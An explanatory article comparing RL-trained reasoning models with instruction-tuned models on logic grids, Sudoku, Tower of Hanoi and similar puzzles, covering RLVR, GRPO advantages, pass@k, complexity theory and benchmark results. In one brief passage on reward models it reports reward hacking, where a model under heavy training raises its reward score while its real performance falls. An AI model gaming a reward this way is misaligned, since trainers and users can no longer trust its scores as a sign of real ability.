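# Reasoning Models Trained with Reinforcement Learning and Instruction-Tuned Models on Combinatorial Puzzles

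## The two kinds of model and the puzzles they are compared on

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it gives an answer. An instruction-tuned model is an ordinary chat model, tuned to follow requests, and it usually answers after little or no written working. OpenAI launched the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and researchers have since compared the two kinds on many tasks. Combinatorial puzzles such as Sudoku, logic grids, graph colouring and the Tower of Hanoi suit this comparison because they have exact rules and a discrete set of possible answers, which a short program can check. A generator can also produce new puzzles of almost any size, so a model is unlikely to have memorised them. Researchers usually measure the gap, which is the reasoning model's accuracy minus that of its instruction-tuned counterpart on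 the same puzzles. The size of the gap depends a good deal on which counterpart the researcher picks, and that choice depends on how developers make the two kinds of model.

### From base model to reasoning model

Both kinds of model begin with pretraining, in which developers train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage of this process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They pretrained the base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on another 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code and other material. For the version with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), this took about 47 days on a large cluster, and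 turning it into a reasoning model took about nine more.

To make an instruction-tuned model, developers first apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the base model to reproduce example answers. They then apply preference tuning, which shifts the model towards answers that people, or another model used in their place, rate more highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this by training directly on pairs of better and worse answers. An older method trains a separate reward model to predict human ratings, then uses reinforcement learning to train the main model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings.

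Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), distillation, or both. In RLVR, a program checks each answer that the model samples, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying RLVR directly to a base model, without SFT. They rewarded the model only for giving a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the required tags. Without being shown how to reason, the model wrote longer answers as training went on and began to check its work and make second attempts. Its answers also mixed English with Chinese and were hard to read. The researchers therefore trained DeepSeek-R1 in four stages: SFT on a few thousand readable examples, RLVR, a second round of SFT, and a final round of reinforcement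 learning that added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Some of that training was on puzzles. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) lists 15,000 logic problems among the reinforcement-learning questions, including ciphers, the arithmetic game 24 and the Zebra puzzle, the classic logic grid. So when a benchmark tests R1 on logic grids, the model has already trained on that type of puzzle, though the individual grids may be new to it. This makes the result weaker evidence about out-of-distribution tasks (those unlike the training tasks in size, wording or kind) than it might seem.

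Developers can also make a reasoning model by distillation, which costs less than reinforcement learning. They collect the written reasoning of a strong model and train a smaller one to reproduce it, or to match the probabilities that the strong model assigns to each token. DeepSeek made six such models, of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, using only supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples. Researchers generally count these as reasoning models, which seems right given how they behave. But their puzzle scores are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, because only the model they learned from was trained with it.

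Nearly all instruction-tuned models have also had some reinforcement learning, so its use alone doesn't distinguish them from reasoning models. *Tülu 3* (2024), which introduced the name RLVR, is a recipe for ordinary chat models that applies it after SFT and DPO. OLMo 2 Instruct, the subject of *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), also ends its training with RLVR, as does the model in the *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025), whose RLVR stage used 10,000 mostly mathematical prompts. DeepSeek-V3, the chat model usually compared with DeepSeek-R1, also had a reinforcement-learning stage.

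In most pairs, the models differ in what they were rewarded for and in how long they reason. A chat model's reinforcement learning mainly rewards answers that people would prefer, perhaps with some brief training on checkable mathematics. A reasoning model's reinforcement learning rewards correct answers over thousands of steps and allows long reasoning. Guo and colleagues allowed R1-Zero 32,768 tokens per answer and later 65,536. They kept learned reward models away from reasoning questions because a model under heavy training finds ways to score well without answering well. In one of their runs with a helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. It is much harder for a model to score well with wrong answers when a program checks them, as in Sudoku.

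In the Olmo 3 family, even the reward is the same for both kinds of model. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter Think and Instruct models go through the same reinforcement-learning stage. The Instruct model starts from a Think checkpoint, and developers then train it on about 2.2 million examples with the reasoning removed. The finished models differ in their use of long reasoning and in the example data and preference pairs that encourage or discourage it.

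### How a reward becomes a change in the model

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, needs several attempts at each question. The model samples a group of answers, the checker gives each one a reward r, and the algorithm computes an advantage A for each:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training then makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely, with a limit on how much one update can change the model. Older methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) train a second network, about as large as the first, to estimate the reward that a partly written answer will receive. GRPO uses the group average instead.

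Suppose a model writes eight answers to one logic grid and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. Each correct answer gets 0.75 / 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58. The same sum for other counts gives:

| Correct out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
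|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none present |

These values use the standard deviation that divides by the group size, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Dividing by one less than the group size would give +1.62 and −0.54 for the group with two correct answers. A single success or a single failure among eight answers gets an advantage of large magnitude. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias of the method, because dividing by a small standard deviation inflates the advantages on questions that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. It also notes that every token in an answer gets the same value, so if a chain of nine sound deductions ends in a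 mistake, training makes the whole chain less likely.

The top row of the table, where all eight answers are wrong, matters most for puzzles. Every reward then equals the mean, so every advantage has a numerator of zero. (Strictly, the formula gives zero over zero, and *OR Else* (2026) includes the small constant that implementations add to the denominator to avoid this.) The rewards therefore give the training no direction, however much reasoning the model wrote. A group of eight correct answers is just as uninformative, but on hard puzzles the failures are the problem. If a model solves grids of some size one time in a hundred, and each question gets 16 samples, the number Guo and colleagues used, about 85% of its groups will contain no correct answer. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) makes the same point about hard questions generally. RLVR gets its signal from puzzles that the model can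 already solve occasionally, which gives trainers a reason to mix in easier sizes.

### What makes a puzzle hard

A small logic grid shows what these tasks involve. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, built a benchmark of 1,000 of them and give this one as their example. Three houses stand in a row. Eric, Peter and Arnold live in them, one to a house; one drinks milk, one water and one tea; their hobbies are photography, cooking and gardening. There are six clues:

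- Arnold is not in the first house.
- Eric drinks the milk.
- The photographer is not in the first house.
- The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
- Arnold drinks the water.
- The milk drinker is not in the second house.

Somebody lives to the left of the milk drinker, so the milk drinker is not in house 1. The milk drinker is not in house 2 either, and so must be in house 3. This means Eric lives in house 3 and the cook lives in house 2. The photographer cannot live in house 1, so Eric is the photographer and the gardener lives in house 1. Arnold does not live in house 1, and Eric lives in house 3, so Arnold is the cook in house 2 and drinks water. Peter is the gardener in house 1 and drinks tea.

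Without the clues, there are 3! = 6 ways to place the names, 6 to place the drinks and 6 to place the hobbies, or 216 arrangements. N houses and M attributes have (N!)^M possible arrangements. The largest puzzles in the benchmark have six houses and six attributes, which gives about 1.4 × 10^17 arrangements.

None of the steps above required a guess, but larger grids often do. The solver has to suppose that Arnold lives in house 4, work out what follows, and go back if that leads to a contradiction. This process, called search, is the main difficulty in satisfiability (finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true) and in graph colouring (giving each point of a network a colour so that no two linked points match). The number of arrangements only roughly indicates how much search a puzzle needs, because a good clue can rule out most of them at once. Lin and colleagues therefore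 add a second measure. They run Z3, a standard automated solver, 32 times on each puzzle and average the number of contradictions that force it to backtrack. A puzzle with no such contradictions can usually be solved by forward deduction alone, as the three-house one was.

Problems of this sort are called NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-hard problem. Logic grids of arbitrary size, satisfiability, and graph colouring with three or more colours are all NP-complete. The label describes how the difficulty of the worst cases grows with size, and a laptop can easily solve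 a single nine-by-nine Sudoku. In routing puzzles, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, a program can easily confirm that a tour visits every city, but not that no shorter tour exists, so a benchmark needs a solver's best answer for comparison.

Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, is hard because its solution is long. The player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another using a third, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This requires no search, because a simple rule gives the solution. The player moves the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it, using the same rule for each smaller stack. But the shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves, so 8 disks take 255 moves, 10 take 1,023 and 20 take more than a million. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) estimates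 about 12 tokens per move, so writing out the answer takes 3,060 tokens for 8 disks and 12,276 for 10, before counting any reasoning. Every test also caps the number of tokens a model may write, and a reasoning model's working normally counts toward that cap. For a cap of 32,000 tokens, *BeyondBench* uses at most 8 disks. Without such a limit, a tester can mistake running out of tokens for a failure of reasoning.

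The remaining source of difficulty is keeping track of the puzzle's state, which nearly every puzzle requires. At each step, the solver must know which disk is on top of each peg, or which digits a Sudoku cell can still take, and one mistake spoils the steps that follow. If a model gets each Hanoi move right 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will solve the 8-disk puzzle about 77% of the time and the 10-disk puzzle about 36% of the time. Writing out the steps should clearly help, because the model can then read the current state from its own text. It may not help as much with search. A fall in accuracy on larger puzzles could come from errors in tracking the state or from difficulty with search.

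Some benchmarks blur this distinction. Srivastava and colleagues label the ten tasks in their "Hard Suite" NP-complete, but Tower of Hanoi and matrix-chain multiplication do not belong there. Tower of Hanoi asks for a list of moves, not a yes or no, and although the list is exponentially long, a simple rule supplies each move. Matrix-chain multiplication asks for the order of multiplying a row of matrices that takes the fewest steps. With matrices of 10 × 100, 100 × 5 and 5 × 50, multiplying the first two first takes 7,500 scalar multiplications, while starting with the last two takes 75,000. The number of possible orders grows exponentially with the length of the row, but dynamic programming, which solves each short stretch of the row once and reuses the result, finds the best order in time that grows only as the cube of the number of matrices. The BeyondBench checker uses this method. The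 problem could therefore be NP-complete only if every problem in NP had a fast solution. The mislabeling is harmless for a leaderboard, but it will mislead anyone who reads a low score on these two tasks as a failure of search.

### Scoring one answer and scoring many

Most results are reported as pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct. Models sample their answers with some randomness, so researchers usually draw several answers per question and average the scores. For DeepSeek-R1, they drew between 4 and 64 per question, depending on the size of the test. On a logic grid, an answer normally counts as correct only if every cell is right.

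Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that nearly everyone now uses. Draw n answers, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong. For the earlier group of eight with two correct, pass@1 is 0.25, and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. The obvious shortcut is to take the observed success rate of 0.25 and compute 1 − 0.75^4, which gives 0.68. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased; on average it comes out too low.

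A group of eight in the GRPO table contains at least one success with probability pass@8, so a model whose pass@8 on a puzzle is near zero has almost nothing to gain from RLVR on it with groups of that size. Pass@k is also used to study what RLVR does. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares trained models with their base models at large k to test whether training lets a model find new solutions or makes existing ones more frequent.

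When k is large, though, a model can sometimes solve a puzzle by guessing, because there may be few possible answers. In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, each character either always tells the truth or always lies. With two characters there are four possible answers, and sixteen random guesses will include the right one 99% of the time. Even for the three-house grid, which has 216 possible arrangements, 128 random guesses would include the right one about 45% of the time. The sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are, also affects pass@k. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, so a comparison at a single temperature may favour one model at small k and the other at large k.

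### Three comparisons and what each holds fixed

The most common comparison tests two separately released models on the same puzzles, with the same prompts and scoring, and often holds nothing else fixed. The best comparisons use matched pairs, in which the two models share a base model or the same weights. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 share a base model, but Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Thinking Out Loud* that R1 is not V3 with reinforcement learning added, because the two were trained separately from that base and with different SFT data. Distilled models need checking one by one. For example, the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* lists Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the starting point of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillation, so comparing that distilled model with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mixes the effect of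 distillation with that of extra mathematical pretraining.

Comparing a longer series of related releases can show how much each training step adds to the gap. Zeng and colleagues tested an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model, a distilled reasoning model of the same size and architecture, and a third model that other developers had made by applying reinforcement learning to the distilled one. On 150 reasoning problems that included Zebra puzzles, the models scored 38%, 58.7% and 62.7% respectively at 14 billion parameters, and 42.7%, 73.3% and 84.7% at 32 billion. Most of the gain came with distillation at both sizes, which shows that a released model can get most of its advantage without reinforcement learning of its own. Reinforcement learning may still have contributed indirectly, since the distilled models were imitating a teacher trained with it.

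Other researchers compare two modes of the same model. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the software switches thinking off by placing an empty reasoning block at the start of the answer. Both modes use the same weights and so share the same training, including any reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of writing out the reasoning and cannot show what reinforcement learning did.

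The non-thinking mode is also an imperfect stand-in for an ordinary chat model. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026) describes it as relatively weak in Qwen3, and further distillation raised the non-thinking score of the 1.7-billion-parameter model by 18.9 points. Comparisons against this weak mode will exaggerate the gap between reasoning and chat models. The gap can also look too small if the non-thinking mode still reasons at length. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on another two-mode model, warns that long thinking examples can dominate joint training, so that the model produces long reasoning even after the user has switched thinking off. To prevent this, the developers paired every training prompt with an answer in each mode, but the thinking answers still contained about 13 times as many tokens as the non-thinking ones.

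The cleanest test of reinforcement learning compares the same model before and after RLVR, so that the added training is the only difference. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) did this with knights-and-knaves puzzles in *Logic-RL*. Interpreting the result still depends on the starting model. A base model may lose points because it ignores the required answer format, in which case some of the improvement is just better formatting. It may also have already been trained on reasoning examples. Ettinger and colleagues, for instance, deliberately included instruction data and thinking traces in the later part of base training. They also warn that leaked test questions can distort such experiments so much that a meaningless reward works as well as a correct one. For their own RLVR runs from the base model, they removed training questions that overlapped with the earlier data.

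A reasoning model's measured advantage can depend heavily on which model it is compared with. On the AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 15.6% at the start of its reinforcement learning and 77.9% at the end, a gain of about 62 points. DeepSeek-V3, the instruction-tuned model from the same base, scored 39.2%, so R1-Zero's lead over it is about 39 points.

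## What theory predicts about the gap

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that process each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, so the number of layers limits how many operations can build on one another before the model produces a token. That token then becomes part of the input, so the next pass through the layers can build on it. Ten thousand tokens of reasoning therefore allow ten thousand sequential passes, while a one-token answer allows only one. On puzzles with many dependent steps, this alone should give a reasoning model an advantage.

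### What written steps make possible

Theorists measure this advantage by asking which problems a transformer could solve with the best possible weights as its input gets longer. If it must answer at once, it can solve only problems in TC0, the class that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve, using gates that compute AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what changes when the number of written steps grows with the input length n:

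| Steps written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | At most the problems that need only logarithmic memory |
| About n | At least every task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, such as following a small puzzle through a list of moves |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly P, the problems with a polynomial-time algorithm |

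These results assume that numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length. The constructions behind the last two rows also need an idealised form of attention, the mechanism that combines information across tokens, and a small change to the standard normalisation step. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result with fixed precision, which is closer to real hardware. With T written steps, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. But the circuit, and therefore the transformer, may differ for each input length.

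The classes in the table do not by themselves prove that written steps add power. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) points out that TC0 and P could still turn out to be the same class, though theorists believe otherwise. But the paper also cites proofs that written steps make transformers strictly more powerful. For example, a fixed-precision transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in a class smaller than TC0, and that smaller class provably excludes some problems the transformer can solve with written steps.

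None of this makes NP-hard puzzles easy, as Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reasoning About Reasoning*. An ordinary computer can simulate one pass over n tokens in about n² operations. If a model could solve an NP-hard problem with reasoning of polynomial length, simulating the model would solve it in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. So unless P equals NP, the length of reasoning needed for the hardest logic grids or graph colourings must grow faster than any fixed power of the puzzle's size.

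The theorems also cover models trained with reinforcement learning. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) proved that if a tester replaces a model's reasoning with filler and demands an answer, the model's accuracy cannot exceed that of the best fixed-depth circuit, whatever its training. They tested this by asking models to combine a list of rearrangements of five objects, a task on which a guess is right one time in 60. After reinforcement learning, small transformers solved 71% to 80% of 32-step problems with their own reasoning and less than 2% with filler. The limit only applies to long problems. Without reasoning, models with two, four and eight layers could follow about 8, 30 and 110 steps respectively. Yet the much deeper Qwen3 models scored at most 3% without reasoning on problems of only four steps, so trained models can fall far short of what theory allows.

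These results compare writing steps with not writing them, but an instruction-tuned model can also write steps. Tomlinson and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether a path connects two points in a network. Its accuracy was nearly perfect with reasoning switched on. With reasoning off, accuracy fell towards chance as the networks grew, but it stayed high when the prompt told the model to think step by step. The same prompt often failed when the task was to decide whether a list held more ones than zeros, because the model refused to count item by item or jumped to a wrong total. Theory therefore predicts a large gap between a reasoning model and one that answers at once. The gap between a reasoning model and a chat model that writes out its working depends on whether the chat model takes enough steps and gets them right.

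### How small errors compound

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and any error ruins the answer. It then completes n steps correctly with probability p^n. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this to find the longest task a model can complete with success rate s, which is ln(s) / ln(p) steps. At 98% accuracy per step, a model has a 50% chance of completing about 34 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 693.

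| Steps | p = 0.98 | p = 0.999 | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 99.5% | 9 |
| 20 | 67% | 98% | 31 |
| 100 | 13% | 90% | 77 |
| 500 | 0.004% | 61% | 61 |
| 5,000 | about 0% | 0.7% | 0.7 |

The two models differ only in how often they make mistakes, but the gap between their scores changes with puzzle length, peaking at about 81 points near 156 steps. A test with only 5-step puzzles would make the models look almost equal. With 100-step puzzles, only one would seem able to reason, and with 5,000-step puzzles, neither would. Researchers have reported three similar regimes of difficulty after testing matched pairs on growing puzzles. The arithmetic shows that such a pattern need not mean that the models reason in different ways.

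Real errors are not independent, partly because models check their work. If a model gets 98% of steps right at first but finds and repairs 19 of every 20 mistakes, its final accuracy per step is 99.9%. Checking and retrying, which DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to do during RLVR, could therefore produce the whole gap in the table without any improvement in first attempts. Checking should help more in Sudoku, where a wrong guess usually leads to a contradiction, than in Tower of Hanoi, where a move can be legal but wrong and the resulting position doesn't show the mistake.

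Errors may also cluster. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and Bei, 2025) argues that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that the success of a long answer depends on a few of these. If so, n should count decisions rather than tokens, and accuracy may fall more slowly than p^n suggests. This seems plausible for a logic grid, where much of the text restates clues. It applies less to Tower of Hanoi, where every move adds another chance of losing track of the disks.

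Errors earlier in a conversation can make a model more likely to make new ones. Sinha and colleagues gave models a running sum to update over many turns and planted wrong totals in the earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even when the models had more than 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were unaffected. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a correct answer instead of continuing the pattern in the text. But the software also removes old reasoning from the conversation, and non-thinking models improved when the researchers removed their earlier turns, so it is unclear from this experiment how much of the benefit comes from training.

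### What RLVR needs to get started

RLVR can improve a model's steps only when some of its answers receive a reward. If the model solves a puzzle with probability r, a group of eight samples contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − r)^8. This is 7.7% for a weaker model with r = 1%, and 83% for a stronger one with r = 20%.

Together with p^n, this makes the result of training very sensitive to the starting model. On a 100-step puzzle, a model with 98% accuracy per step succeeds 13% of the time, and 68% of its groups contain a success. At 95% per step, it succeeds 0.6% of the time, and fewer than 5% of its groups contain a success. The same training could therefore work for the first model and fail for the second. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) explains that some versions of GRPO, such as DAPO, discard groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong and sample other problems.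 This makes better use of each training batch, but it doesn't help the model solve puzzles it always fails.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested the start-up condition directly. They trained small transformers on a text puzzle in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. They varied the training text to control how often the base model switched to the hammer after the key failed, then applied GRPO. In 138 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch for none of the nine kinds of obstacle, and in 53 it learned to switch for all nine. The best predictor was the expected number of groups containing a successful switch, which they calculated before training. The chance of learning was 10% at about 10 expected groups, 50% at 35, and 90% at 80.

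A low success rate may just mean that training takes longer. At one level of rarity, no run learned the switch with the original amount of training, but 15 of 20 did with four or eight times as much. The threshold of 35 is specific to this puzzle and training recipe, and the largest model had only 85 million parameters, so it would be a mistake to apply the number to a modern reasoning model.

According to the mathematical model in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), RLVR can never raise a success rate that is exactly zero. In practice, it is hard to tell zero from a low rate, since a model that solves a problem 10% of the time will still fail eight times in a row 43% of the time. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) follows 3,795 problems on which a model had no success in its first eight samples. By the end of training, the model had solved about 65% of them at least once. This cumulative count would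 rise somewhat even without learning, because each problem gets more attempts, but practice on other problems probably helped too.

Easier puzzles can also get training started. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which a model must follow a chain of links to its end. It proves that a one-layer transformer rewarded only for the final answer learns to follow the chain link by link if enough training examples start near the end. The model can then follow longer chains than it saw in training. Without those short examples, even exponentially long training leaves the model almost unchanged.

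Rewards can also reinforce the wrong steps. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) divide the chance of a correct final answer when the model takes a given step by the chance when it does not. In their simplified model of RLVR, training makes the step more likely only if this ratio is above one. For example, a blind guess on a knights-and-knaves puzzle with two characters is right 25% of the time. If a sound first deduction raises the chance of success to 50%, the ratio is two and training reinforces the deduction. If the model is so poor at the later steps that it guesses anyway, the ratio is one and training does not reinforce the deduction.

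### The multiplicative barrier

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, use the p^n model to argue that RLVR can create new abilities by improving old ones. A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time will solve the whole problem only 0.24% of the time, which they call a multiplicative barrier. If training raises its step accuracy to 70%, it will solve the problem 16.8% of the time. At 30% step accuracy, 94% of groups of eight attempts at a single step would contain a success, against about 2% for the five-step problem, so it makes sense to train on the steps.

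They did this with four invented algebra systems, including a simplified Enigma machine and a Rubik's cube. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO on one-step problems only, then tested them on problems of two to five steps. Of the test problems that the models had failed in all 128 samples before training, 22.6% became solvable at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%. The product of the step accuracies correlated with accuracy on whole problems, at between 0.69 and 0.96. But Llama and Gemma got worse at some steps they had already mastered.

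This is good evidence that better steps can produce large gains on longer problems. It is weaker evidence of new abilities, because 128 failures do not show that a problem was impossible. A model with a 0.24% success rate would solve it at least once in 128 samples only about 27% of the time. The tests also involved no search, since each problem was a short calculation with a known sequence of operations. Solving a hard Sudoku also requires deciding what to try and when to give up.

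### Predictions that experiments can check

- Taking away the written steps should remove most of a reasoning model's advantage on long puzzles, however much reinforcement learning it has had.
- If independent errors explain the gap, the logarithm of each model's accuracy should fall in a straight line as the number of steps grows. Copied mistakes would make the line bend downwards, and so would an output cap. Successful checking would make it flatten or fall less steeply.
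- If checking matters more than accurate first attempts, the gap should be wider on puzzles where mistakes cause contradictions, such as Sudoku, than on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with equally many steps.
- RLVR should do little for a model that almost never solves the training puzzles. Adding easier puzzles or more training should help it most.
- If RLVR mainly improves individual steps, training on small puzzles should help with larger ones of the same kind, and much less with puzzles that need different steps.
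- The gap could widen or narrow as models get larger, depending on the puzzle. Suppose a larger pair makes half as many errors per step as the pair in the table, so that p is 0.99 and 0.9995. The gap then shrinks from 77 points to 59 on 100-step puzzles but grows from 61 to 77 on 500-step puzzles.

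## Comparisons of released models on puzzle benchmarks

If small errors compound, the gap between reasoning and instruction-tuned models should be narrow on easy puzzles, wide on harder ones, and narrow again on puzzles that are too hard for both. Scores on the ZebraLogic benchmark follow this pattern. Lin and colleagues generated 1,000 logic grid puzzles, 40 for each of 25 grid sizes, from two houses with two attributes to six houses with six. Each prompt included a solved example and asked for reasoning followed by a solution in a fixed format. An answer counted as correct only if every cell was right. They do not report a cap on output length.

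| Possible arrangements | Puzzles | o1 | GPT-4o | Gap | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 320 | 97.2% | 80.0% | 17.2 | 98.4% | 84.7% | 13.7 |
| 1,000 to 1 million | 280 | 92.1% | 19.6% | 72.5 | 95.7% | 28.9% | 66.8 |
| 1 million to 10 billion | 200 | 78.0% | 2.5% | 75.5 | 73.5% | 4.0% | 69.5 |
| Over 10 billion | 200 | 42.5% | 0.5% | 42.0 | 28.5% | 1.0% | 27.5 |
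| All | 1,000 | 81.0% | 31.7% | 49.3 | 78.7% | 36.2% | 42.5 |

R1 beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the chat models, by more than 40 points overall. The size of that gap depends on the mix of grid sizes. The two models would look fairly close if the benchmark had only the smallest grids, and would be about 70 points apart if it had only the third group. The smaller grids are also no longer useful for comparing strong reasoning models, because by early 2025 R1 was already solving more than 95% of the 600 puzzles in the first two groups.

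The gap also depends on the scoring method. R1 filled in 80.5% of individual cells correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 54.3%, a difference of 26 points, compared with 43 when only perfect grids count. Cell scores overstate the ability of weak models, though, because random guessing would get between 25% and 29% of the cells right, depending on how the cells are averaged. Llama-3.1-8B got 13.7% and Phi-3.5 got 6.0%. Bad reasoning alone is unlikely to produce scores that far below chance, so many of their answers were probably missing or unreadable.

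### What the extra tokens bought

The chat models wrote out some reasoning because the prompt asked for it. GPT-4o averaged 544 tokens, while o1-preview, an early version of o1, averaged 5,346 hidden reasoning tokens plus 402 in its visible answer. The gap on ZebraLogic is therefore between short and long reasoning, and theory about models that answer without writing out any steps does not directly explain it.

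More attempts closed much of GPT-4o's gap with o1-preview, but only when the correct answers were picked out using an answer key, which a user would not have. Lin and colleagues sampled 128 answers per puzzle from GPT-4o and counted a puzzle as solved if any was right. This raised the score from 31.7% to 69.1%, compared with 71.4% for o1-preview. The 128 answers would take about 70,000 tokens, twelve times what o1-preview used. Without the answer key, the gains were small. Choosing the most common values among 32 answers gave 38.0%, and choosing with a reward model gave 33.9%. Telling GPT-4o that its answer might be wrong and asking it to check gave 33.0%, and asking a second time lowered that to 32.1%.

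Making the chat model larger helped mainly on small grids. The 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 solved 39.4% of the puzzles in the group with the smallest grids, and the 405-billion-parameter version solved 81.3%. In the third-smallest group, the larger model solved 1.5% and the smaller one solved none.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The main ZebraLogic results include DeepSeek-V2.5, an older chat model that scored 22.1%, but not DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base. R1 had also trained on Zebra puzzles. Lin and colleagues ran o1 three times and kept the best result, while they ran the other models once. That probably added little to a 49-point gap, but differences in age, size, pretraining data and number of tokens generated could all have added more. Comparing released models cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of reinforcement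 learning.

### An apparent exception

BeyondBench seems to contradict these results. Srivastava and colleagues tested 101 models on 44 kinds of generated problem and concluded that "thinking" models barely improve on standard ones. Across the whole benchmark, the thinking version of Qwen3-4B scored 60.8% and the standard version 58.6%. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the scores were 69.2% and 69.0%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

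The token counts suggest that the standard Qwen3 models also ran with thinking on. On the hard suite, ten tasks that include Sudoku, logic grids and Tower of Hanoi, the standard Qwen3-4B averaged 5,812 tokens and the thinking version 5,931. On the easy suite, the standard version averaged more tokens than the thinking version, 3,091 against 2,552. Qwen3 reasons at length unless the software switches thinking off, so it was most likely left on. Elsewhere in the paper, Srivastava and colleagues say that ordinary models average 1,200 tokens on hard tasks and thinking models more than 4,800, but the standard Qwen3 models do not fit that description. The reported gains of 2.1 and 0.2 points therefore seem to come from comparing one reasoning model with another.

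BeyondBench includes a real pair, the thinking and instruction-tuned versions of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The instruction-tuned version averaged 2,520 tokens on the hard suite and scored 45.6%, while the thinking version scored 41.5%. This result is surprising, and it varies by task. The table gives nine of the ten tasks. "Readable" is the share of answers that matched the required format.

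| Task | Instruct | Thinking | Tokens, instruct | Tokens, thinking | Readable, instruct | Readable, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability | 19.7% | 47.0% | 56 | 5,947 | 100% | 56% |
| Cryptarithmetic | 24.1% | 31.4% | 165 | 6,757 | 100% | 99% |
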